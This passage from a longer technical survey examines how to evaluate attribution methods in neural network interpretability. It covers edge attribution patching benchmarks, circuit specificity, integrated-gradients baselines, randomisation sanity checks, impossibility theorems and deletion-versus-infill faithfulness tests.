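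| Method | CPR: names, GPT-2 | CPR: names, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: colours, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: names, GPT-2 | CMD: names, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: colours, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
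| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG on inputs performs best on average among the methods they tested, though several others are competitive.

Surprisingly, exact patching does better than EAP-IG on GPT-2 but worse on Qwen-2.5 by both measures. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The gradient methods also score edges separately, so this second problem can't explain on its own why they did better.

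The researchers also tested the methods on a small model trained to contain a known circuit. They measured how often each method scored an edge inside the circuit above one outside it, which would happen about half the time by chance. EAP did so 73% of the time, EAP-IG 71% on inputs and 81% on activations, and exact patching only 28%. Having too few examples should push a method's result towards 50%, not well below it, so something else must also have gone wrong with exact patching.

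The benchmark is also less useful for anyone who wants small circuits. It gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so circuits with less than a tenth of the edges account for only a tenth of either score. This may be why EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching are nearly tied on CMD for GPT-2 Small, although Hanna and colleagues found a large gap between patching and both gradient methods in circuits of a few hundred edges.

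Other competition entries changed how edges are selected instead of how they are scored. One team removed edges whose EAP-IG scores had an unstable sign, positive on some examples and negative on others. Combined with two other changes to the selection, this raised CPR for the names task on Llama-3.1 from 2.08 to 2.39, but lowered it on Gemma-2 from 3.20 to 3.01. Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly best overall, and did not compare how much computation the methods needed.

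### Another path, and how large a circuit is

EAP-GP, a variant from 2025, changes the path to avoid regions where the gradient is flat. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared it with EAP-IG on two versions of GPT-2 Small, the first given ordinary further training and the second trained to resist small adversarial changes to its embeddings. On the names task, the area under the faithfulness curve for EAP-IG was 0.87 on the first version and 0.60 on the second, while for EAP-GP it was −0.97 and −0.70. A negative area means that many of the circuits did worse than the network running on the altered text. These areas are not comparable with CPR because they use a logarithmic size axis, on which a perfect method would score about 10.4.

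This is weak evidence against EAP-GP. No public code existed, so Elimadi wrote a new implementation, which used one shared path instead of the original method's separate path for each component. Elimadi could not rule out a bug and drew no general conclusion. A different way of selecting edges, which kept the circuits connected, did not change the ranking of the two methods.

Elimadi's main results show why the size of a circuit means little unless the researcher states how faithful it had to be. With EAP-IG, the ordinary version of GPT-2 Small needed at most 1,000 edges for a faithfulness of 0.85, 4,000 for 0.90 and 16,000, about half the network, for 0.95. The hostile-trained version needed at most 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 edges for the same thresholds. Whether its circuit is smaller than the ordinary version's therefore depends on the threshold.

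### Circuits that look alike for every task

A circuit can pass these tests and still reveal little about a particular task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured two further properties in five language models on six tasks. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of the task, and specific if it differs from the circuits for other tasks. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that ranked in the top 10% by score on at least half of the task's examples.

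| Parts scored with EAP-IG | Typical share of an example's parts that are in the task's circuit | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward modules | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The large parts were consistent but not specific, and the neurons were the reverse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward modules. One of the other three was an attention head that mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

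The removal test is harsher than the intervention whose effect EAP-IG estimates. Li and Subramani set activations to zero, which also removes whatever a component contributes equally to both the original and altered texts. A module could therefore contribute something specific to addition and still be necessary for every task. They report the same conclusions when they replace activations with averages, but that also differs from swapping in activations from the altered text. The large overlap between circuits does not depend on the removal test, however. On average, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of the components that appeared in either.

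Li and Subramani also scored the same components with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods shared only 23% of their components, so changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. It is therefore risky to assume that a behaviour has only one circuit, even when removing the circuit that one method found clearly harms performance.

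### Which parts matter and what they represent

EAP-IG is most useful for choosing which parts of a network to examine. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used it to follow circuits through the training of the Pythia models, each of which has 154 saved versions. They considered patching more accurate but too slow for so many versions. They found that the attention heads performing a given function could change during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

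The scores alone could not have shown this. The list of important edges would have changed when one head took over from another, and a reader might have concluded that the model had switched to a new algorithm. To identify the algorithm, Tigges and colleagues also intervened on particular paths through the network and measured each head's behaviour, for example whether it copied a name from earlier in the text.

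Mueller and colleagues use interchange interventions in a separate part of their benchmark to test claims about what a representation encodes. One hypothesis is that a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether to carry a one. A carry is needed for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47. If a researcher finds where the model stores this and copies the value from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. With directions found by distributed alignment search, Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer 65% of the time at the best layer. A researcher could use an EAP-IG score for an edge into that layer to estimate how far a patch would move the model away from 42, but not to predict that the new answer should be 32.

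## Checking scores against small edits of the input

A common way to check attribution scores is to pick an example where one word determines the correct label. Changing "right" to "wrong" in "They said it would be great, and they were right" makes a positive sentence negative, so "right" should get a high score when the attribution method is applied to a sentiment classifier.

The check resembles the sensitivity axiom. In his slides, Potts states the axiom for any two inputs that differ in one feature. For example, if a model outputs "positive" for (1, 0, 1) and "negative" for (1, 1, 1), the second feature must have a nonzero score. But integrated gradients guarantees this only when one of the two inputs is the baseline. With an all-zero baseline, the second feature of (1, 0, 1) scores 0 because its value is the same as in the baseline.

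### What the check assumes

The check assumes that the model responds to the edit as people do. If a classifier ignores "right" and "wrong" and relies entirely on "great", a faithful score for "right" would be about zero, and the check would count that score as a failure, much as the box test penalised pixels on the butterfly's leaf.

The check also assumes that the score measures the response to that particular edit. A score compares a word with the baseline, which is usually a padding token or a vector of zeros, not the replacement word. Suppose a model adds up one number per word, and an empty slot counts as 0. If "sleepy" and "hungry" both add 2, "sleepy" scores 2 even though replacing it with "hungry" changes nothing. If "sleepy" adds 0 and "hungry" adds 2, "sleepy" scores 0 even though the replacement changes the output by 2. Both scores are exact, but they measure the effect of filling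 an empty slot with "sleepy", not of replacing "sleepy" with "hungry".

### One difference between two sentences

Geiger and colleagues applied this check to BERT in their 2021 study of entailment. As mentioned earlier, first-layer scores tended to be higher at the one position where two sentences differed than at a random position where they matched. Their example is "Every sleepy cat meows" and "Some hungry cat meows". The right label is neutral, but it would be entailment if the adjectives matched. (The example does not quite fit the description, because "every" also changes to "some".)

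The researchers used the first layer because importance in later layers tends to concentrate on the marker at the start of the text, from which the classifier reads its answer. The differing positions had positive scores on average, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p < 0.00001. This test ranks the differences between paired scores by size and checks whether the positive and negative differences balance. In the appendix text, the "Matched" positions are mistakenly described as positive and the most important. In the figure caption, the "Different" positions are described this way, which is the only reading that fits the argument.

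The p-value is good evidence of a systematic difference, but it does not show how large or reliable the difference is. With 10,000 pairs, a simpler test that only counted which position scored higher would give p < 0.00001 even if the differing position scored higher in just 52.5% of them. A difference that unreliable would be little help in explaining a single prediction.

The comparison may also have been too easy. The sentences come from a template with twelve slots, and a filler token goes in each empty slot. "Every baker eats no bread" has five words and seven fillers. The differing position always has a word in at least one of the sentences, but a randomly chosen matching position may have a filler in both, and the appendix contains no rule against this. A method could therefore pass just by scoring words above fillers.

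For some sentence pairs, there is no particular reason to expect the differing word to score highly. "Every baker eats some stale bread" entails "every baker eats some bread", and the two sentences differ only in the word "stale". Removing that word makes them identical, but the right label is still entailment, so "stale" does not decide the answer here.

### Right, wrong and "said"

Potts tried a smaller version of the check in his course notebook, with three pairs of sentences. In the first pair, one sentence ends in "they were right" and the other in "they were wrong". In the second, "they" were right or wrong to say it would be great. In the third, they said it would be stellar and were correct or incorrect. He computed each sentence's scores for the logit of its true label, using a RoBERTa sentiment classifier for Twitter posts and a baseline of padding tokens.

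In his recorded Stanford lecture, Potts describes most of the results as intuitive. "Great" scored highly in positive sentences, while in negative ones "wrong" scored highly and "great" scored lower. However, within a pair, the score for "right" is a contribution to the positive logit, while the score for "wrong" is a contribution to the negative logit. The notebook also rescales each sentence's scores separately, so their sizes cannot be compared between sentences.

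The score for "said" is easy to explain after seeing it. Potts explains that "said" outscored "great" because the verb modifies the sentiment of what follows. That may be true, but a higher score for "great" would have seemed just as reasonable. Nor can we use the edit from "right" to "wrong" to predict the score for "said", which appears in both sentences.

The classifier wrongly labelled the last sentence, "they were incorrect", neutral instead of negative, although "incorrect" counted towards negative. Potts guessed that the model was doing fairly well on this example and had missed "for some incidental reason". He called the results as a whole "a reassuring picture" of a model that uses its features systematically. This was a classroom demonstration, and he presented his explanations as guesses. But if an expected score, an unexpected score and a wrong prediction can all be reassuring,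 it is hard to say what result would have counted against the scores.

### When the edited input is the baseline

Using the edited sentence as the baseline makes the score measure the right edit, but it also makes the check circular. Every unchanged word scores zero because it matches the baseline, so by completeness the changed word's score is the whole difference, F(x) − F(x′). If the output changes at all, the edited word has the largest absolute score, however the model works.

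For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 for "great" and x₂ is 1 for "right" or −1 for "wrong". The output rises from −1 at the baseline (1, −1) to 1 at the input (1, 1). "Right" scores 2 and "great" scores 0, although "right" would have no effect if x₁ were 0. With an all-zero baseline, each word scores 0.5.

The integral is unnecessary here, as it is when swapping a whole representation, because subtracting the two outputs gives the same answer. Baseline Shapley would also pass the check for the same reason, so the check can't help anyone choose between it and integrated gradients.

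The scores are less predictable deeper in the network. After the first attention step, the vector above "great" can contain information about whether the sentence ends in "right" or "wrong". The vector can then differ between the two sentences and get a nonzero score that depends on how the model spreads information between words.

### Healthy images as baselines

A 2025 medical paper gives the formal version of this argument and also makes a good case for edited baselines. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, explain diagnoses by comparing a diseased image with a healthy version of the same image. (The first author is Alexander Geiger, whereas Atticus Geiger led the BERT study.)

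Let S be the set of pixels that differ between the diseased image x and its healthy version x*. The paper calls x* a perfect counterfactual baseline if the classifier's output for it is neutral and S is a minimal set of pixels responsible for the prediction. Its first proposition then has two parts:

- IGᵢ = 0 for every pixel outside S.
- The scores of the pixels in S sum to F(x) − F(x*).

The paper describes this as perfect attribution, but the same equations hold for any two images and any classifier with suitable gradients. The first part requires only that the images match outside S, and the second then follows from completeness. Suppose a classifier recognises a disease from the combination of a shadow on the lung and a hospital's label in the corner of the scan. If the healthy version removes the shadow and keeps the label, the label scores zero, and the doctor can't tell from the scores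 that the classifier uses it.

The argument for such baselines is that they help explain why the classifier considers this patient ill instead of healthy. A black baseline can fail to show this. In oesophageal manometry, which records pressure along the gullet, a disease can appear as an absence of normal pressure. The diseased region is then dark, so it barely differs from a black baseline and gets scores close to zero. A healthy version of the image has normal pressure there, and the path from it to the patient's image is more likely to pass through plausible recordings.

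Perfect healthy versions are rarely available, so Geiger, Wagner and colleagues generated approximate ones in two ways. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compressed the image into a short code, which they adjusted towards the healthy class using feedback from the classifier. A diffusion model added noise to the image, then removed it while steering the result towards healthy images, without using the classifier. The table shows how much of the attribution fell outside the region annotators marked as diseased.

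| Explanation | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Integrated gradients, blurred baseline | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Expected gradients, training examples | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Integrated gradients, healthy version from VAE | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Integrated gradients, healthy version from diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Pixel differences only, VAE | 87% | 97% | 89% |
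| Pixel differences only, diffusion | 91% | 97% | 90% |

The last two rows show that integrated gradients does more than list the changed pixels. Generated images differ slightly from the original almost everywhere, and the gradients give more weight to the changes that affect the classifier. If only one word changes, it receives the entire change in the model's output, so the scores are more likely to be informative when they divide that change among thousands of pixels.

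The table still measures plausibility, because a classifier may use pixels outside the marked region, a possibility the paper's own deletion tests left open. Under a second proposition, the distance between a baseline's scores and the ideal scores from the first proposition is at most a constant times the baseline's distance from the perfect counterfactual. A closer baseline therefore has a smaller maximum error, but its actual error may not be smaller.

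### Scores from random networks

Scores can also look right when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. They reported that the explanations remained similar, both visually and numerically. If so, the explanations are unlikely to describe what the network learned in training.

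Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to that paper, argued that the result for integrated gradients came from the way the researchers had compared the scores. The images were handwritten digits on black, and the baseline was black as well. Nearly 80% of the pixels therefore scored zero for every network, and shared zeros raise a rank correlation. For two lists of random positive numbers, setting the same half of the entries to zero in both is enough to push it above 0.8. The original comparison had also used absolute values, which hide changes of sign. The reply recalculated the correlation between scores from the trained network and scores from the randomised one, averaged over 50 images:

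| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | about 0.4 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | 0.0 |

The remaining correlation of 0.4 arises because both networks received the same image, so each pixel's displacement was the same for both. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the digit images by random vectors instead of gradients, the correlation was 0.424. They added that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy, only that the earlier paper did not seem to show it was untrustworthy.

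Later that year, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues addressed these objections in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and also reported signed correlations. For Inception v3, the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. But the outline of a bird was still visible in its integrated gradients picture after they randomised several blocks of layers. Guided backpropagation did much worse, because its pictures stayed almost unchanged throughout.

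Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on digits with shuffled labels. These networks had memorised the wrong answers, yet the integrated gradients pictures still clearly showed the digits. They thought an analyst could mistake these pictures for legitimate explanations. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, also produced pictures that resembled some of the explanations. They warned of confirmation bias, because someone who sees the edges of a bird may take them as the reason the classifier labelled the image "bird".

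The papers on the two sides agree more than their titles suggest. The signed scores depend on the trained weights, but much of what people see in the pictures comes from the input. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation with integrated gradients on an Inception model and also found that rank correlations fell to near zero once the last layer was random.

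Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised a different objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network may respond mainly to it. The pictures from the trained and random networks could then be similar because the task is so simple, and their similarity wouldn't be evidence against the explanation method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where a trained network had to respond to something more specific, and guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test. They didn't test integrated gradients, but they concluded that the randomisation test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

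Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found that randomising the weights substantially changed the explanations, and inferred that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That inference is too strong. A method that used the network's weights to generate meaningless noise would also pass, because different weights would produce different noise.

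Simple programs can highlight the expected words in a text without using the model, as the edge detector does for images. A fixed list of sentiment words would highlight "great" and "wrong" in Potts's sentences, and a program that marked the difference between two sentences would pass the single-difference test on every pair. Matching their results is therefore weak evidence that a score describes the model.

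### Measuring the response first

A better check replaces the expected response with the measured one:

1. Choose the edits before looking at any scores, and include some that people expect to make no difference.
2. Choose one output for both versions of each sentence, such as the positive logit minus the negative logit.
3. Run the model on both versions and record the change in that output.
4. Compute the scores, with something other than the edited sentence as the baseline, and compare them with the recorded changes.
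5. Repeat the comparison with a randomised network and with a simple rule that doesn't use the model, such as a word list.

Measuring first changes how one should read the scores:

| Measured response to the edit | The word scores high | The word scores low |
|---|---|---|
| The output changes | The score fits the response | The score misses the response |
| The output stays the same | The score looks right but does not fit the response | The score fits the response but looks wrong |

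The bottom row is counterintuitive because when the model ignores the edited word, a high score passes the original check and a low one fails. A mismatch means that the score is a poor guide to the effect of that edit, but not always that the calculation is wrong. For example, "sleepy" can correctly score 2 against an empty slot and still be interchangeable with "hungry".

For the sentence pairs in the BERT study, one could make the differing words match, run BERT again and record whether its output changes. If the differing position scored just as highly in pairs where the output stayed the same, the scores would reflect the visible difference between the sentences rather than BERT's use of it. Editing some of the matching positions too would show whether they matter less, which was an assumption of the original test.

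Testing the guess about "said" takes more than one edit, because the guess concerns how two words combine. One could run the classifier on "They said it would be great" and "They said it would be awful", then on the same sentences with "knew" in place of "said". If the classifier has learned that "said" weakens the claim that follows, changing "great" to "awful" should move the output less after "said" than after "knew". An equal or larger change after "said" would be evidence against the guess.

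Another option is to build a task in which the right features are known in advance. Yona and Greenfeld drew a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing beside a handwritten digit. They trained one network to name the digit and a second to identify the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. Neither network could do this without using the relevant object, so the two should get different explanations for the same image. In the examples they show, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

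The guarantee is weaker when a network makes more mistakes. In a harder version, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The network's accuracy was about 77%, so some of its predictions may have depended on the wrong photograph. For those images, an explanation that highlighted the baboon could have been correct.

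## Whether a score predicts the effect of an edit

Suppose a small network computes the function f(x) = x − 2 × ReLU(x − 1) of one feature x, which rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and then falls with slope −1. With a baseline of 0, where the output is also 0, completeness makes the score of x equal to the output.

| Input | Score of x | Effect of raising x by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
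| 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.1 |

At 1.5 the score is positive, although raising x lowers the output. At 2 the score is 0, although the output is still sensitive to x. The inputs 0.5 and 1.5 have the same score, but the same edit moves their outputs in opposite directions. More integration steps would not help, because these scores are exact. Another complete method would not help either, because the only feature must receive the whole total.

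### No better than guessing

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that this problem is general. It treats an attribution as evidence in a hypothesis test. A user sees the scores but not the model, and answers a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output.

Two rates measure the accuracy of the answers: how often the user says yes when the truth is yes, and no when the truth is no. Someone who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time has rates of 70% and 30%. The two rates add up to 100% for any way of guessing, so the scores are useful only if they let the user exceed that total.

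According to the theorem, no rule for reading the scores of a complete and linear method can guarantee rates of correct answers that total more than 100%. The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so the rate for each answer is the lowest across all models for which that answer is right. Linearity matters here mainly for models that add up a separate function of each feature, where a feature's score must depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

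The result requires two conditions. First, the model class must contain models that behave one way near the input and quite differently farther away, a condition neural networks easily meet. Second, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, or at least some of the baselines must if there are several.

The proof works by building two models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores. Suppose the input is 2, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about values of x between 1.5 and 2.5. One model has slope −1 throughout that range and slope s between 0 and 1.5, so its score at 2 is 1.5s − 0.5. A suitable choice of s gives any score. For example, s = 7 gives 10, s = 1/3 gives 0 and s = −3 gives −5.

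The other model rises with slope 1 between 1.5 and 2.5, and its score is 1.5s + 0.5, which is also 10 when s = 19/3. A user who sees a score of 10 must treat the two models alike. If the user says yes with probability p, the answer is right with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling one, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Seeing the scores of other features would not help, because we can add the same functions of those features to both models.

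Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three uses of attribution. The first is describing how a model behaves near an input. The second is finding spurious features, where a user might take a score near zero as a sign that the model ignores a feature. The third is recourse, or finding a change that would reverse a decision, such as a change in income that would lead a bank's model to approve a loan it had rejected.

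Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. They distinguish the two models above, with slopes of −1 and 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues confirm that the gradient works for sufficiently local questions. Averaging gradients over a path fixes saturation, but it also includes slopes at points irrelevant to a small edit of the input.

### Trained networks and direct measurement

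Because models built for a proof can be very different from trained ones, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on tabular and image data. They compared the conclusions drawn from several methods' scores with the networks' actual behaviour and reported the results as ROC curves. These curves plot the share of true cases a rule catches against its rate of false alarms as its threshold varies. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and the complete and linear methods often did little better, so the difficulty also arises outside artificial functions. The experiments don't show how often it arises in language models.

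Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding on the question first and then running the model on the relevant edits. For the rise-and-fall function at 1.5, one extra run shows that raising the input to 1.6 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.4. A question about a range of edits takes more runs, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove guarantees for this approach. If 1% of the possible edits would reverse a decision, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If only 0.1% would, the sample needs about 3,000 edits for the same chance.

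That takes much more computation than the few hundred gradients that integrated gradients often needs, and each new question requires new runs. In return, it answers the user's actual question. But it only works for people who can run the model, and a rejected loan applicant usually can't.

### How much the worst case matters

A rule that fails for some conceivable model can still work well on the models people use, if their gradients change slowly enough. Suppose a network's gradient changes by at most C per unit of distance, and the baseline is a distance D from the input. The average gradient along the path then differs from the gradient at the input by at most C × D/2. With C = 0.1 and D = 2, dividing a feature's score by its displacement gives its slope at the input to within 0.1.

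But D is often large. If each pixel runs from 0 to 1, the distance between a black 100 × 100 image and a white one is 100, and with the same C the error could be as large as 5. The actual error may be far smaller, but smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that. The guarantee is much stronger when the baseline is close to the input.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar condition in a different way. It starts with all the functions that could be the model, given the model's prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it narrows these down to a less complex set, where complexity is measured by how well the functions in a set can fit random labels (Rademacher complexity).

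By this definition, the gradient at one point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function can have a given slope at a point and do almost anything elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the model comes from a class with low gradients and curvature, or if someone attests that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. This is compatible with the finding that gradients work locally, since they may work only over a range too small to be useful. The proofs about gradients use the slope at the input, not an average along a path, so they don't establish whether integrated gradients are informative. But Günther and colleagues cite the impossibility theorem in support of the broader conjecture that only simple functions have useful explanations of this kind for every input.

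They also call current local explanations "meaningless" unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This seems about right for a loan applicant who receives only a list of scores, and they doubt that such a list could satisfy the EU AI Act's provision on explanations. The claim is too strong for a developer, who can vary the feature and check whether the output changes as the score predicts.

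Scores may fail to predict the effect of an edit even when the function is simple. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features, responds to the theorem by contrasting the complicated piecewise functions of Bilodeau and colleagues with its own impossibility result, which needs only one group of correlated features in a very simple function. The earlier product x₁x₂ at (2, 3) illustrates the difficulty, because removing either feature lowers the output by 6, and so does removing both. To predict the single removals, the scores would have to be 6 and 6, but these add up to 12, twice the drop from removing both. One score of 6 for the pair, counted only while both features are present, predicts all three results. *Sum-of-Parts* overlooks Bilodeau and colleagues' proposal to query the model directly when it says that they offer no clear way forward.

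A more basic reply is that a score covers the whole path from the baseline, so nobody should read it as the slope at the input. At x = 1.5, the score of 0.5 is exactly how much the output would fall if x returned to 0. None of the original axioms requires a score to match the effect of a small change at the input. On this view, the theorem rules out one common way of reading integrated gradients, but not the method itself. That is correct, but it makes the scores much less useful for recourse and debugging, which usually depend on edits other than a return to the baseline. With several features, completeness guarantees a correct prediction only when all of them return to the baseline together.

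### Removing the important words

Tests on text usually check something less demanding than the effect of one particular edit. Researchers remove the highest-scoring tokens, or everything except those tokens, and see what happens to the output. If r is the set of top tokens, the two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without r)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(r alone)

If an attribution is good, removing the highest-scoring tokens should greatly lower the predicted probability (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those tokens should barely lower it (a low sufficiency value). The two measures can disagree. When a review contains both "great" and "superb", and either word is enough for the model to call it positive, "great" passes the sufficiency test, but removing it doesn't change the prediction.

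Both measures involve texts that nobody would write. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual such texts are for Gemma-2b, a small language model. They counted an altered sentence as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original film-review sentences. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, replacing the highest-scoring tokens with a mask or an "unknown" token made over 93% of the sentences unnatural. Erasing the tokens did so for 20% to 81%, depending on which attribution method had picked them. As with randomly altered pixels, a change in the output may reflect only the strangeness of the input. But for a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, no replacement made more than 2.3% of the sentences unnatural.

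Their own test uses a second language model as an editor. They mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and have the editor fill the gaps with words that should change the predicted label. If the label stays the same, they mask another 10%, and so on up to 50%. With better scores, they should have to mask fewer tokens before the label changes. The table gives the average share they had to mask for the fine-tuned Gemma, with a version of Pythia as the editor.

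| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient (sum of absolute values) | 33.5% | 29.1% | 42.9% |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| Random tokens | 44.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |

Integrated gradients did about as well as picking tokens at random, and two other editors gave similar results. KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores by sampling, was no better. This fits the theorem, since these are the two methods in the table that are complete and linear in their exact form. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used an all-zero baseline and only five steps, though integrated gradients has needed hundreds on other language models. They also rescaled each label's scores before subtracting one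 set from the other, which destroys completeness. The failure may therefore come from a rough approximation.

### The replacement changes the verdict

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the attributions fixed and changes only how the other words are removed. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. The words with the highest attributions are "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, so these two preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. Replacing the other words with words from other examples gives 0.61, so the same two preserve only 39%.

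They then repeat the test with 50 random word sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the attribution beats, which is 92% with deletion and 68% with infill. Removing almost any words can change the output a lot, so a large drop is weak evidence without this comparison.

The main experiments covered seven language models and four English datasets, and scored words by attention weights or by plain gradients. Some of the win rates depended heavily on the replacement:

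| Model and task | Scores | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, entailment | attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, entailment | gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen, entailment | attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews | attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama-3.2 on entailment, attention ranks slightly above the gradient under deletion but far below it under infill. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the replacement moved the attention scores across the threshold for positive evidence, a win rate of 55%. The other 23 verdicts stayed the same, but a researcher who tests only one replacement can't tell whether the choice affects the verdict.

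When the edit was deletion, the attributions did worse than random words in 18 of 56 configurations, and 14 of those involved gradient scores. Half of the 18 had win rates above 45%, so some may be hard to tell from chance. Basu and Chakraborty found the clearest failures where function words at the start of a sentence had the highest gradient scores.

They recommend reporting both replacements and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty. This is sensible, although agreement between the two doesn't prove the result is right, because infill can also produce odd text, such as the review "gorgeous a seductive an" in the example above. They did not test integrated gradients, but the choice of replacement can affect the results for any method. Liu and colleagues' Gemma results also changed when padding tokens replaced zeros.

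### Agreement and validity

If the verdict depends on the intervention, a claim of faithfulness should specify one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this into their definition. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The scores predict the observed effect of each intervention to within the tolerance.
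- **Validity.** The model's training included the altered states that the interventions produce, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

The rise-and-fall function shows why the family of interventions matters. At x = 1.5, the score of 0.5 correctly predicts that resetting x to 0 will lower the output by 0.5. To predict the effect of raising x by 0.1, one could divide the score by the displacement of 1.5, which gives an average slope of 1/3 and a predicted rise of 0.033. The output actually falls by 0.1. Only the first prediction is within a tolerance of 0.05.

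An edit may be invalid even if the scores predict its result perfectly. For example, replacing a word with a mask token may be valid for a model trained to fill in masks but invalid for one that has never processed them. Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods generally fail on agreement, because nothing in ordinary training makes a model close to linear over the changes people care about. They argue that methods based on removing words fail on validity, because the usual replacements are unlike the training data. Both arguments are reasons to expect failure, not measurements of it, so a particular model could still pass.

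For a model that generates text, the family of interventions must also specify what happens to the words already generated. Suppose a model reads a number in the prompt, writes an intermediate result and then gives an answer. Editing the number may change the answer mainly by changing the intermediate result. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that scores for the prompt alone leave out this indirect influence. Their method adds up influence along chains of generated tokens. If the answer takes 10% of its weight directly from the number and 90% from the intermediate result, which in turn takes 80% of its weight from the number, the number's total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. But the method replaces negative scores with zero, so it can't predict whether an edit would make the answer more or less likely.

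Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, and their definition supports the design of the company's language model, Steerling-8B. The model is trained with random tokens masked, so masked tokens are a normal input for it and can represent absence. To score a token, they mask it, run the model again and record the change in the output. The score therefore matches the effect of masking that one token by definition. A more demanding test would use the scores to predict the effects of edits that weren't used to compute them, such as masking two tokens at once. As with x₁x₂, adding two exact single-token effects can give twice the actual effect of masking both.
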